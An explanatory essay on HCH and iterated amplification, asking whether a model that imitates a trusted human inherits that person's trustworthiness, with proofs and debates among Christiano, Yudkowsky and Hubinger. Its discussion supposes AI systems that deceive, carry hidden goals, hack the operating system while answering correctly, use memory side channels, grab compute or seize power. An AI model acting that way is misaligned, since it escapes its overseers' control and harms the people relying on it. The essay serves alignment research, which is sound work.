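# Does a faithful imitator of human answers inherit the trustworthiness of HCH's human?

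## HCH, its human, and the model put in the human's place

HCH is an imaginary procedure in which a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, each of which can consult further copies. The name stands for "Humans Consulting HCH" and is recursive, like the procedure. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), first published in January 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called it the best way he then knew to specify exactly "a human's enlightened judgment", which roughly means what a person would conclude with far more time and help than anyone gets.

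Nobody can build HCH, since it needs unlimited copies of one person, all answering instantly. It serves as a target for iterated amplification, Christiano's research programme, which aims to train AI systems whose answers approach HCH's. Any version that runs on a computer must replace the person, in practice with a language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. The person was the reason to trust HCH's answers, so it is an open question how much of that trust carries over to a model that answers as the person would.

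### The definition, and how the recursion ends

Christiano defines HCH using a man named Hugh and a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. The Hugh it imitates therefore has a machine too, which imitates a Hugh with a machine, and so on.

In symbols, write H(Q, M) for the answer Hugh gives to Q when he can put questions to a machine M. HCH is a machine for which

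M(Q) = H(Q, M) for every question Q.

Mathematicians call a solution to an equation like this a fixed point, because when Hugh has M as his helper, his answers are the same as M's.

The equation can hold without anyone working on the questions. Suppose Hugh hands every question to the machine unchanged and reads out the reply. Then H(Q, M) is M(Q), the equation becomes M(Q) = M(Q), and every machine satisfies it, including one that gives the same reply to every question. A commenter on the post, cousin_it, raised a worse case, a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer, which would also be a fixed point. Christiano agreed that when the questions are not well-founded, meaning that a chain of subquestions can continue forever, specifying the human does not determine a unique HCH. Ruling out the bad solutions would then take extra work.

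The remedy is to make every chain of questions end. Richard Kennaway, also commenting, suggested that Hugh ask only questions that are "smaller" than the one in front of him, under some ordering in which questions can't keep getting smaller forever. Uniqueness then follows by induction. Hugh answers the smallest questions without asking any others, and each larger question, up to Q, depends only on answers that are already determined. The commenter Vaniver described how Hugh might work in practice. Hugh answers what he can and splits up what is too complicated. He can also pass along a count of how often the question has been divided, and when he is stuck he reports back that he made no progress.

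We can also number the levels. Let HCH₀(Q) be Hugh's answer with no machine, and let HCHₙ(Q) be his answer when his machine is HCHₙ₋₁. Ought, a research organisation that studied how to split reasoning into small tasks, preferred a budget. In Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, the whole tree may make at most n calls to a person. Whoever asks a subquestion says how much of the remaining budget it may use, and the answer comes back with the amount it used. HCH is the limiting case, with no bound on n.

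A node is any place in the tree where one question gets one answer. A leaf, or base case, is a node where someone answers without asking anything further. Under each of these rules, the tree has leaves. Without them, no node could ever produce an answer, because each would first need answers from the nodes below it.

Leaves also make up most of a bushy tree. cousin_it asked Christiano to imagine a tree with ten levels, where each person has one day and can ask the next level ten questions. A billion of its 1,111,111,111 nodes, or 90%, are leaves. Christiano guessed that the people in such a tree might get from knowing no calculus to general relativity, at least if they could also pass each other references to material without copying it out, but he said most people are less optimistic. cousin_it was less optimistic too, arguing that a day is not enough to become fluent in calculus.

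### A small tree worked by hand

Ought's example is the question "What is 351 × 5019?" Suppose Hugh finds this too much for one sitting and asks three subquestions: 300 × 5019, 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019.

- The copy who gets 1 × 5019 answers 5,019 straight away. This is a leaf.
- The copy who gets 300 × 5019 asks a further copy for 3 × 5019. That copy is a leaf too and answers 15,057. The first copy adds two zeros and sends up 1,505,700.
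- The copy who gets 50 × 5019 asks for 5 × 5019, hears 25,095 from another leaf, adds one zero and sends up 250,950.

Hugh adds 1,505,700, 250,950 and 5,019 and answers 1,761,669. The tree has six nodes, three of them leaves. Only the Hugh at the top saw 351, and the copy who worked out 3 × 5019 did not know what the result was for. A question about medicine or policy gives a tree of the same shape, but combining the answers takes judgement instead of addition.

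### Why the person was worth trusting

The reasons to trust such a tree are fairly ordinary. The organisers can choose a particular person, get to know them and instruct them. Each task is short. William Saunders, who set out Christiano's approach in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), allows between 15 minutes and a day per task and mainly requires that the person try to be helpful. Ought similarly instructs the person at a node to return whatever is most helpful to the one who asked. Saunders also expects people to use common sense about human motives, and to reach solutions that other people can follow and that are less likely to contain strange surprises.

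Christiano does not think this makes the tree secure. Some input, perhaps a misleading philosophical argument or blackmail, might turn a person who reads it against the project, and that person could then pass the same text on to others. The more copies there are, the more likely it is that at least one will turn. Christiano proposes restricting what anyone may read. He speculated that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably unsafe. The smaller figure is about the number of two-word phrases possible with a 10,000-word vocabulary.

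Saunders points out that with so few inputs, one could write down the person's response to each and use the table in the person's place. At 15 minutes an entry, filling it in would take one person about 2,850 years without sleep, but the table would contain only that person's answers. With longer questions, there are far too many possible inputs for any table, so an imitator has to supply answers that nobody wrote down.

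"Trust" here covers both motives and knowledge, which Christiano separates in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018). He calls an AI aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants. An assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned if the assistant believed the person liked apples and was trying to please them. Knowing more would make the assistant better at the job but not more aligned. Christiano admits that the definition is imprecise, partly because it is unclear how words like "intention" and "motive" apply to an AI system.

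He makes a corresponding distinction between benign and malign failures. In a benign failure, the system performs badly because it does not know how to handle something new, as when a leaf answers 15,075 to 3 × 5019. In a malign failure, the system still acts competently, but for a goal that nobody intended. For example, a leaf asked to summarise a drug's trials might have every fact it needs but misreport them because a false summary makes the top node more likely to recommend the drug.

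Benign failures can still be disastrous when the stakes are high, and an outside attacker can exploit them. Christiano worries more about malign failures because they systematically push the world toward somebody else's ends. He concedes that the distinction is not always clear. If a system guesses a person's preferences slightly wrong and then searches very hard for the plan that best fits the guess, the small error turns into optimisation against that person.

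With Hugh in the tree, everyone expects benign failures, because he gets tired and makes slips. The organisers count on there being no malign ones because they know him. Replacing him with a model can change trust in competence and trust in intentions independently. The model may be much better at pharmacology than Hugh, while its developers have much weaker grounds for any belief about what it is trying to do.

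Critics dispute whether even an all-human tree deserves trust. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who suggested the recursive acronym, objects that aligned parts need not make an aligned whole, because good people who each carry out one small part of a huge computation cannot steer it if none of them understands what it is doing. Christiano agrees that good parts are not enough, and hopes to combine them without setting off harmful optimisation. To focus on the question about imitators, this section assumes that he succeeds and the all-human tree is trustworthy.

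### HCH^P, the version with a predictor

In his own post, Christiano already defines a version of HCH in which a prediction of the human replaces the human at every node. For any prediction algorithm P, HCH^P is "P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCH^P".

He warns that this is "totally different" from P's prediction of HCH, as the multiplication shows. In HCH^P, one run of P predicts what Hugh would write if asked for 3 × 5019. Another predicts what he would write for 300 × 5019 once he had the reply 15,057. The last run predicts what he would write at the top of the tree once he had the three products. Each run predicts how one man would do one short task. P's prediction of HCH is a single guess at what the whole ideal tree would return for 351 × 5019.

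Christiano expects HCH^P to make worse predictions in general, but to be easier to implement. It is probably easier because researchers can collect training data by letting Hugh consult the current machine and recording what he writes, whereas nobody has ever seen an output of HCH to train on. In a comment on the post, Rafael Harth builds HCH^P up level by level, starting from a predictor of the person alone. Each level needs its own round of training, so the full infinite version can't be built.

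He thought HCH^P could at best match P's capability while still reflecting the person's enlightened judgement. He expected that it would probably be less capable than P, and he found it unclear whether it would still reflect the person's judgement at all. The two aims are in tension, since a more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to serve that human's interests.

The same post defines a related scheme, max-HCH^A, in which a reinforcement learning algorithm A, which learns by trial and reward, produces whatever output a human who can consult max-HCH^A will score highest. Training rewards A for the human's approval, not for resembling the human.

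### Programs that call a language model on parts of a question

Ought's programming tutorial *Recursive amplification* gives a short working program with much the same structure as HCH. The program takes a question, such as "What is the effect of creatine on cognition?", and a depth. At depth 0, the language model answers directly. At depth 1, the model proposes subquestions and answers each one directly, then the program pastes these answers above the original question as background information and the model answers it. At depth 2, the subquestions get subquestions of their own. With Hugh in the model's place, the program would be very nearly HCHₙ. In both, whoever answers a subquestion does not see the question it came from.

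*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a more elaborate recursive language-model program, designed to let models handle texts too long to read in one go. The program stores the text as a variable in a Python session. The top-level model, the root, at first receives only a description of the text, such as its length and opening words. It writes code that reads pieces of the text and can call a language model on any number of them. The program runs the code, shows the root a shortened printout, and repeats until the root sets a variable named "Final", whose contents become the answer.

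The recursion also had a depth limit. At depth 0 the root has no sub-calls, at depth 1 its sub-calls are plain language-model calls, and at greater depths the sub-calls can recurse. The main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5 as the root and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls below it, so at depth 1 GPT-5-mini answered every sub-call directly.

On a test that requires comparing nearly every pair of entries in a long list, GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100. The recursive program scored 58 at depth 1 and 76 at depth 3. But with the open model Qwen3-Coder, the score on a related test fell from 48 at depth 1 to 26 at depth 2, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to coding errors that spread through the sub-calls. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with other models, also found that accuracy dropped at depth 2. In one apparently benign failure, the task was to find an item planted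 in a long text, and the sub-calls produced physical constants from the model's memory without searching the text.

These programs need a way to stop, just as Hugh does. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a program that stops recursing when the text fits into a single call, and otherwise splits the text and calls itself on the chunks. This implements Kennaway's rule about smaller questions. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), a computation that never returns to the root has no formally defined output, and the experiments have a fixed step limit.

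Zhang and colleagues' program resembles HCH^P in structure, but it never has the model predict what a person would say. They scored it on correct answers, not on whether a person would have split the task the same way. They trained one small model to imitate 1,000 recorded runs, but those runs came from a larger language model. They also describe guardrails for such systems as "highly underexplored".

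### What can sit at a leaf

The simplest node at which to replace the human with a model is a leaf, which only has to read a question and answer it. A person can do this, though slowly and at some expense, and the person's answers are the standard for any imitator.

The model closest to the person is one trained on that one person's answers, which is what HCH^P calls for if the human in its definition is Hugh. Collecting enough answers would be hard, because if Hugh spends 15 minutes on each, 10,000 answers would take him 2,500 hours, well over a working year. Developers would therefore probably start from a model trained on many people's writing and adjust it to imitate Hugh, using whatever answers he had time to give.

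They would start from a base model, which is trained only to predict the next piece of text across the work of an enormous number of writers. It continues documents, so a user who wants an answer has to write a prompt that an answer would naturally follow, often by putting worked examples first. Researchers at EleutherAI, a group that builds and studies open language models, ran an early experiment of this type on nested arithmetic. With ten worked examples in the prompt, their model got about 15% of the simplest expressions right when it answered directly. Those errors showed a lack of competence, and newer models do far better. A base model's intent is harder to identify, because the writers of its training text include careful experts as well as liars and advertisers, and the prompt only partly determines which of them the next answer will resemble.

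Most programs in use put a chat model, such as GPT-5-mini, at the leaf. Developers make a chat model by training a base model further to act as a helpful assistant, usually with example answers to copy and then with rewards for answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. The reward stage brings it nearer to max-HCH^A than to HCH^P. The chat model may well be more useful at a leaf than Hugh would be, but its developers later trained it to get good ratings and correct results, and its answers are not those that any particular person would have given.

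The substitution argument holds that replacing the person with an accurate imitation leaves the tree as trustworthy as before. This is easiest to state for the model trained on Hugh's own answers, because it is at least clear whom that model has to match.

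## The argument that an exact imitation is as safe as the person

Suppose a developer had an exact imitator of Hugh, one that no test on its text could tell apart from him, however many samples the tester took. For that case the substitution argument is short, and most of it is a theorem. It needs four premises:

1. The all-human tree is trustworthy.
2. A node affects the tree's output, and the world outside the tree, only through what it writes.
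3. On every input a node can receive, the imitator's writing has the same probability distribution as Hugh's.
4. Given its input, each call to the imitator is independent of all the others, as if a fresh copy of Hugh took each one.

Premises 2 to 4 imply that a tree of imitators produces each possible output with the same probability as a tree of Hughs does. Together with premise 1, this implies that the tree of imitators is trustworthy too.

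"Writing" in premise 3 covers subquestions as well as answers. A node that splits a problem differently from Hugh produces a different tree, even if it handles the replies as he would. The premise is about distributions because Hugh does not always write the same thing. If he wrongly answers 15,075 to 3 × 5019 on two tries out of a hundred, an exact imitator does so equally often, though not necessarily on the same tries. Premise 4 excludes, for example, a program that reuses one random seed for every call, so that all the copies make the same mistake together.

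### Induction on the depth of the tree

Let HCHₙ be the tree of Hughs with n levels below the top, and let Iₙ be the same tree with the imitator in place of each Hugh. The claim is that HCHₙ(Q) and Iₙ(Q) have the same distribution for every question Q and depth n.

At depth 0 there is one node and nobody to consult, so the claim is just premise 3.

Now assume the claim for depth n − 1. Write h(w | t) for the probability that Hugh writes w next when the exchange so far reads t, and i(w | t) for the imitator's probability. Suppose the top node asks one subquestion q, hears a, and answers y. With Hugh at the nodes, the probability of that whole exchange is

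h(q | Q) × HCHₙ₋₁(a | q) × h(y | Q, q, a).

With the imitator it is

i(q | Q) × Iₙ₋₁(a | q) × i(y | Q, q, a).

The first and third factors are the same in both trees by premise 3, and the middle factors are the same by the assumption about depth n − 1. By premise 4, the middle factor depends only on q, not on anything elsewhere in the tree. A longer consultation adds more factors of the same two kinds. Summing over all the exchanges that end in y gives the probability of the answer y. That probability is therefore the same in both trees, so the claim holds at depth n.

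Hugh's private thoughts don't enter the calculation, because they affect the rest of the tree only through what he writes. In the multiplication example, if he gets each of the six nodes right 98% of the time and any error makes the final answer wrong, his tree is right with probability 0.98⁶, or about 89%. The imitator's tree has the same probability of being right, although the two trees may give different answers on any one run.

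Premise 3 only has to hold for inputs that have some chance of appearing in the all-human tree, since exact imitators pass each other the same distribution of questions as the Hughs would. The proof also covers trees that mix people and imitators, so a developer can use imitators at the leaves and keep people everywhere else. However, the proof requires every chain of questions to end, since otherwise two trees whose nodes behave identically can still give different answers.

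### Hidden extra aims

Yudkowsky doubts most of Christiano's programme but accepts this part of it. In a 2018 critique, he wrote that an exact imitation of a human has "exactly the same alignment properties as the human". He called some people reasonably aligned, naming Christiano and the researcher Carl Shulman. He said he would be more or less content for someone to give them the keys to the universe, expecting them to hand the keys back later.

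Yudkowsky liked imitation because it avoids a difficulty he calls "X-and-only-X". A developer who trains an AI by reward can reward some easily checked property X, but wants an output made for X and nothing else. Yudkowsky's example is a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. The developer can easily run the program on many scrambled cubes, count the moves and reward short solutions. Checking that the program does not also modulate the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals is much harder. The program earns the same reward for solving cubes whether or not it sends the signals, and nobody knows how to write a reward for the absence of every possible extra effect.

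Exact imitation avoids this problem without a detector. If Hugh writes the cube solver, it contains a transmitter only if he put one there, and by premise 3 his imitator is exactly as unlikely to do so. Yudkowsky said clearly that this guarantee depends on exactness, and that an imitation only good enough to fool a human judge would not have it.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would solve the problem, but he did not think it was plausible. He hoped instead to have a smarter overseer inspect the weaker system's reasoning, and to search for situations where the system would behave badly.

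Yudkowsky finds exact imitation implausible because copying someone exactly is harder than outdoing them. A Go program that beats the nineteenth-century master Shūsaku is easier to build than one whose games a scholar cannot tell from Shūsaku's. People are far cleverer than pocket calculators, yet they need pencil and paper to imitate one. By the same reasoning, an exact imitator of Hugh would need all of Hugh's abilities on top of its own. Its developers would have to trust a system probably smarter than any human to imitate him honestly, before they had the trustworthy system that the imitation was meant to give them. Christiano said he totally agreed. Both men accept the theorem but doubt that anyone will be in a position to apply it.

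### Outer alignment at optimum

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, approached exact imitation from machine learning. Training adjusts a model to lower its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the ones the developer wants. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) separates two questions about this process. The first, outer alignment, is whether people would like a model that really was trying to minimise the loss. The second, inner alignment, is whether training produces such a model.

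He had already stated the outer question more precisely. Let L be a loss function, and let M* be the set of all models that achieve the lowest possible value of L. Then L is *outer aligned at optimum* if every model in M* is trying to do what we want.

Hubinger's main example of a loss that probably qualifies comes from imitative amplification, the version of Christiano's scheme that trains by imitation. Amp(M) is the procedure in which a human answers a question while consulting a model M. The developer trains M to imitate Amp(M), and the human gets better help as M improves. A model with zero loss on every question answers exactly as Amp(M) does, so it satisfies Christiano's equation M(Q) = H(Q, M). If the chains of questions end, the optimum is therefore HCH, a tree made only of people.

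Hubinger prefers imitation to training on human approval, as in max-HCH^A, because the optimum of approval training is a tree in which people alternate with models that say whatever will earn approval, and nobody knows how such a tree behaves. He hopes that with imitation all the optimisation comes from the people, though he adds that this depends on who they are and what policy they follow. He also notes that training reaches HCH only in the limit of infinite data, model size and training time.

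One commenter asked why Hubinger's definition includes the word "trying," since a literally optimal model ought to do what we want and not merely try. Hubinger answered that HCH is the true optimum of imitative amplification and still has benign failures, so a definition that required success would exclude HCH.

Some researchers reject the division into outer and inner alignment. *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2023) summarises an essay by Alex Turner. The usual plan is to write a loss function that captures what people want, train an AI on it, and get the AI to care about nothing else. Turner argues that each step contains a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. Imitation makes the first step easier, since Hugh's recorded answers stand in for a description of what he wants,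 but it doesn't help with the last step.

Lukas Finnveden (2021), in *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, extends Hubinger's claim to prediction in general, because imitating a person means predicting what they will do and then doing it. He argues that a model which answers every question correctly has no "wiggle room" to work against anyone, since any change to an answer would make it wrong. This is most convincing when a question has one right answer. Hugh might reasonably answer many questions in several ways, and a model could choose the answers that suit a plan while still matching how often he gives each answer to each question taken separately. Premise 3 holds for such a model, but premise 4 fails.

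Finnveden follows Hubinger in defining an "optimal" model as one that has the lowest loss on every input it ever receives, including those after training. Optimality is hard to confirm because a model with other aims could predict perfectly on all the training and test data and give up accuracy only once people rely on it.

Another of his distinctions clarifies premise 3. A model trained on one person's labelled answers learns to predict what that person would write if someone handed them the input x. In the notation of causal inference this is p(y | do(x)), where the person stays fixed and only the question changes. A model trained on existing text learns p(y | x), in which x is also evidence about who is writing. If a page begins "Hi I'm Lukas and", the model's prediction depends on what sort of person introduces himself that way. The substitution argument needs the first kind of prediction.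 If a subquestion reads like something from a conspiracy forum, Hugh still answers it as himself, but a base model may well predict the forum's next post.

### An imitator that seized power would be a bad imitator

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, 2025), Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind defend a weaker conclusion that does not require the imitation to be exact. They argue that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would very probably not take control of the world and then cause or allow human extinction.

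They open by arguing that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation in two ways, and easy to tell from a person. An advanced imitator will probably imitate well, so it will probably do neither. They conclude that anyone who disagrees bears the burden of proof and should be extremely careful at every step. They spend most of the paper rebutting six attempts to meet that burden.

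The argument needs only a much weaker version of premise 3, in which the imitator can differ from Hugh in many ways as long as it doesn't seize power. But its conclusion is also weaker. Cohen and Hutter are concerned only with extinction, so a leaf could misreport a drug trial without contradicting anything they say. They also reason from what people have done in ordinary human circumstances, and nobody has ever been one of a billion copies answering fragments of a question. Their argument makes it likely that one imitator with one question will behave like a person. Extending this to a whole tree requires something like the induction above, along with the trustworthy human tree in premise 1.

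John Wentworth (johnswentworth) sees the same gap. In a 2021 discussion, he gave the general argument that an AI that imitates humans is at least as safe as the humans. If it imitates people who are working on AI alignment, its chances of success are no worse than ours, and perhaps better, because the simulated people may have more time. He added that the imitation has to be correct and that the people imitated have to be doing the research they would actually do. HCH relaxes the second condition by replacing ordinary research with a tree of short tasks, and Wentworth expected it to do much worse than ordinary research in both safety and capability.

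### Copying Bob

Wentworth was commenting on a proposal by Hubinger (evhub, 2021). *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* suggested training a *myopic* model, one whose goals concern only its next output and not that output's consequences. Hubinger argued that such a model could imitate a process like HCH and would have no reason to deceive anyone. Yudkowsky replied that finding such a model was the hard part, and compared the remaining steps to planning what to do after belling the cat.

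Another commenter, Edouard Harris, tried to restate the dispute through an imaginary man called Bob, who is clever and whom everyone trusts to want the best for humanity. Suppose engineers could copy Bob's brain into software and run it a million times faster. If they had a year left before someone built artificial general intelligence, they could give the simulated Bob a million subjective years to work out how to make the world safe, and then do as he advised.

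Nobody can copy a brain like that. So, in Harris's reading of Hubinger, engineers would train a model on what Bob says and does, speed it up and treat it as Bob. The argument is that the model will be smart because Bob was, and will also share his trustworthiness as long as training does not add deception. Harris thought myopia mattered here only as a safeguard against that deception. The copy would still plan toward long-range goals, as Bob does. He compared the scheme to overclocking, in which someone takes a weak system they trust, runs it faster, and hopes it stays trustworthy.

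Harris then guessed that Yudkowsky's objection would be "find me a Bob that you trust enough" to put through this. Harris thought this objection was very strong, though perhaps not fatal. Yudkowsky replied with a different one, that nobody will have a copy of Bob good enough to do the work of an army of Bobs, in the way Bob would do it, until many years after the world has otherwise ended. "The imitated Bobs are imperfect," he wrote, and if they scale up to vast amounts of work, they kill you.

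In his revised summary, Harris said the main risk was inaccurate copying rather than the choice of Bob, even if the copying errors were random. He said a team that could make the errors small enough would in effect have built general AI, and that other people would have built it years earlier by an easier route. Yudkowsky called this "closer". He added that sufficiently extreme uses would break even a faithful simulation of Bob, because they would break the real Bob, but he expected HCH schemes to fail long before that point.

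Hubinger agreed with Yudkowsky's objection, at least as an answer to Harris's version. If developers train a model until it behaves like Bob, with no other guarantee about it, he wrote, "that's clearly not a safe model to amplify", and it is probably not even safe to train. He expected them to get a mesa-optimizer, a model that searches for ways to reach a goal of its own, whose goal happens to produce Bob-like behaviour in training. But he thought that amplifying the real Bob would very probably be safe and superhuman. He planned to find a kind of model that is actually trying to imitate the amplified Bob and can do so safely. He admitted that most kinds of agent given that aim would go wrong, for example by acquiring more computing power to imitate better.

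None of the three denies that a tree of real Bobs, or of exact copies, would be about as safe as Bob, except in the extreme cases Yudkowsky mentions. They disagree about whether developers can get a copy that deserves the same trust, and Hubinger concedes in his reply that matching Bob's behaviour in training is not enough to show that a copy deserves it.

The speed-up in the story is less of a problem than it looks, because running a copy faster does not change what it writes. Living for a million years might change it, and no one knows what the real Bob would be like after that long, so an imitation would have nothing to match. HCH avoids this by giving each copy a short task and then starting a fresh copy. A million years of work is about 365 million one-day tasks, and cousin_it's ten-level tree has 1.1 billion nodes, roughly three times as many.

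More recent proposals still rely on running AI systems fast, but the systems no longer imitate a particular person. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests having trustworthy AI systems of about human ability work on the remaining alignment problems at extremely high speed and volume, in the hope that their training to follow instructions will carry over to that work. Yudkowsky remains unpersuaded by such plans. In a later exchange, collected in *All of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, he describes such a system as "a machine actress playing an Eliezer-level intelligence". He says the plan fails at its first step if it is hard to get trustworthy work out of the actress over a thousand years' worth of thinking.

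### Inheriting the person's faults

An exact copy of Hugh makes his arithmetic slips and has his blind spots. A misleading argument is as likely to turn the copy against the project as it is to turn Hugh. A leaf model that never gets 3 × 5019 wrong is better at the job than Hugh, but it no longer satisfies premise 3, so anyone who trusts it needs a further argument that all its differences from him are improvements.

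An exact imitation would also inherit any tendency to deceive. In the discussion of Hubinger's post, the commenter dxu, arguing on Yudkowsky's behalf, asked why an accurate imitation of a process that would deceive people should not deceive them as well. Hubinger said that it obviously would, and that the answer was to imitate a process that would not deceive people. Imitation is needed because HCH itself is far too inefficient to run. An imitation is practical to run, but it is at best as safe as HCH.

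An exact imitation of HCH would also share the limits of its ability. Hubinger expects that an HCH of carefully instructed people is more likely to be too weak to compete with other AI systems than to be misaligned.

The theorem also compares the two trees on the same questions, but replacing Hugh may change which questions people ask. An attacker with a copy of the imitator can test a million manipulative messages overnight and keep the ones that work, whereas somebody would notice if the attacker tried this on the real Hugh. The more exact the imitation, the more likely those messages are to work on every other copy and on Hugh. The organisers could reduce this risk by guarding the model and restricting its inputs, as Christiano wanted to do for the people in the tree.

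### Acting through the computer

Premise 2 is easy to accept for a person at a desk who can only send notes. But an imitator is a program, which can affect the computer it runs on in ways that never appear in its answers.

A commenter on Hubinger's definition turned this into a general objection. Suppose any model M has the lowest possible loss, and another model M′ first hacks the operating system and then answers every question exactly as M does. If the loss depends only on the answers, M′ also has the lowest possible loss. But M′ is not trying to do what anyone wants, so no loss function of this type is outer aligned at optimum. M′ is also a counterexample to the substitution argument if "writing" means only the text of the answers.

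Hubinger replied that he counts all possible input and output channels when he treats a model as a function. On that reading, whatever M′ does to the operating system counts as output, so its outputs differ from M's and it does not match Hugh.

This saves the definition but weakens premise 3 somewhat. Hugh's recorded answers don't show what a model should do to a computer's memory, so developers have to supply a separate standard, presumably that the model should do nothing beyond the computation they intended. Training that compares the model's text with Hugh's gives M and M′ the same score, so the data provide no basis for choosing between them. Yudkowsky's cube solver shows the difference between a model's text and its effects on memory. An exact imitator of Hugh's text won't write a program that secretly transmits through the computer's memory, assuming Hugh wouldn't, but matching his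 text doesn't prevent the imitator from transmitting that way itself while it writes.

Counting every channel also raises a new problem. A commenter on *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* pointed out that a model with access to all channels might get its lowest loss by taking over the world and feeding itself only questions it can answer perfectly. Hubinger describes a milder case in amplification, where a model that optimized to reduce its later losses might give simpler, and so less useful, answers to make the human who consults it easier to predict.

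Finnveden answered that an optimal model should be one that predicts each word correctly, whatever questions come next. He thinks ordinary training selects for this. Suppose a model always receives a small penalty for predicting a certain label but then gets ten easy questions. Training pushes the model away from that label each time it chooses it, and Finnveden expects it to stop in the long run. The commenter tentatively agreed for the simplest training method, but thought the opposite could happen if developers also tune the training settings in an outer loop.

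Finnveden would leave side channels out of the definition of alignment and handle them separately. Cohen and Hutter doubt that a model would find one by accident, because engineers take great care to make computers behave as specified. Handling side channels separately seems right for the tree. Whether a program can reach the network or the operating system depends on the machine and its permissions, and engineers can restrict those without knowing anything about Hugh.

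## What counts as a faithful imitation

The induction works for an exact copy of Hugh, but nobody expects to have one. A developer will have an imitator with some small error. How much safety that provides depends on how the developer measures the error, because the usual measures differ greatly in how much weight they give rare disasters.

Suppose a single leaf, considered apart from the tree, has to say whether a drug's trials found it safe. Through a rare lapse of judgement, Hugh would write a disastrously false answer with probability one in a billion. Let h(y) be the probability that Hugh gives the answer y, and i(y) the probability that the imitator does. If C is the set of disastrous answers, then h(C) = 10⁻⁹, and the developer wants to know how large i(C) could be.

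### Total variation distance

The total variation distance between Hugh and the imitator is the largest gap in probability for any set of answers E:

TV(h, i) = max |h(E) − i(E)|.

The total variation (TV) distance between Hugh's and the imitator's answer distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they share no possible answers. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, explain it with a game in which a judge sees one answer and guesses whether it came from the person or the model, which are equally likely. The best possible judge is right with probability (1 + TV)/2. At a distance of 0.001, that is 50.05%, barely better than chance.

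But a distance of 0.001 still allows i(C) to be as high as 0.001 + 10⁻⁹, so the imitator could give the disastrous answer about once in a thousand tries, a million times as often as Hugh. The same reasoning applies to Cohen and Hutter's argument that an imitator that seized power would be easy to tell from a person. A small total variation distance limits the imitator's chance of seizing power to the human's chance plus the distance, and the distance may be much larger than the human's chance.

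*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents an imitator that asks the human when it is unsure. The paper argues that we should worry much less if imitation raises an event's probability from 1% to 2% than from 10⁻⁹ to 1%. People keep truly devastating events below 1%, so a very low human probability is some evidence that the event is very bad. Total variation distance barely distinguishes the two changes, since both come to about 0.01.

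### KL divergence and log loss

KL divergence measures how badly one distribution predicts samples from another. For an imitator predicting Hugh it is

KL(h‖i) = Σ h(y) ln(h(y)/i(y)),

where the sum runs over all the answers Hugh might give. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Language models learn by reducing log loss, which is −ln i(y) for each answer y that a person wrote. Kang and Hashimoto point out that the average log loss equals KL(h‖i) plus a constant that reflects how unpredictable the person is, so lowering one lowers the other. A low KL divergence also guarantees a low total variation distance, because TV² ≤ KL/2 (Pinsker's inequality). To guarantee a distance of at most 0.001 this way, the developer needs a KL divergence of at most two millionths of a nat.

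Log loss does very little to discourage answers that no human would give. Such answers never appear in the training data, so they raise the loss only by taking probability away from real answers. Suppose the imitator copies Hugh perfectly, except that it reserves a fraction m of its probability for inhuman answers. Each real answer then has its probability multiplied by 1 − m, and the average loss rises by −ln(1 − m), which is very nearly m for small m. If m is one in a million, the loss rises by about a millionth of a nat per question. For comparison, Kang and Hashimoto found that a model's log loss on newspaper headlines averaged 20.5 per headline, even for those that followed directly from the article.

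So a KL divergence of a millionth of a nat allows i(C) to reach about one in a million. That is much lower than the bound from Pinsker's inequality, but still a thousand times Hugh's probability.

The penalty is larger for the opposite mistake, giving too little probability to an answer Hugh might give. If Hugh gives some answer once in a million tries and the imitator gives it once in a trillion, the average penalty is about 13 millionths of a nat. If the imitator gives it zero probability, the penalty is infinite. An uncertain imitator therefore minimizes its expected penalty by giving a little probability to everything a person might conceivably write. Kang and Hashimoto found that 35% of the 300 headlines they checked contained facts missing from the article, such as the day of the week. A model that gives these headlines a high probability has to make up days for other articles too.

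A similar problem arises when the model is not capable enough to fit the data. Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models*, imagine training on a mixture of poems by four-year-olds and articles from a leading mathematics journal. A model penalized heavily for unrealistic output might do best to write only children's poems. Without that penalty, it may produce journal-style articles with invalid proofs. Hanneke and colleagues therefore score a model both on how well it covers the real data and on how rarely it produces nonsense, and they add feedback that labels invalid outputs. A follow-up, *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case* (2024), found that much less of this feedback can be enough when the model family contains the true distribution and training uses log loss.

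Swapping h and i in the formula gives KL(i‖h), which is infinite if the imitator gives any probability to an answer Hugh would never write. Keeping KL(i‖h) small would therefore rule out such answers, but Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, note that training an imitator can normally be expected to make only KL(h‖i) small. The swap also helps less when Hugh's probability is tiny but not zero. With KL(i‖h) limited to a millionth of a nat, the imitator could still give the disastrous answer about 230 times in a billion, compared with about 1,000 under the same limit on KL(h‖i).

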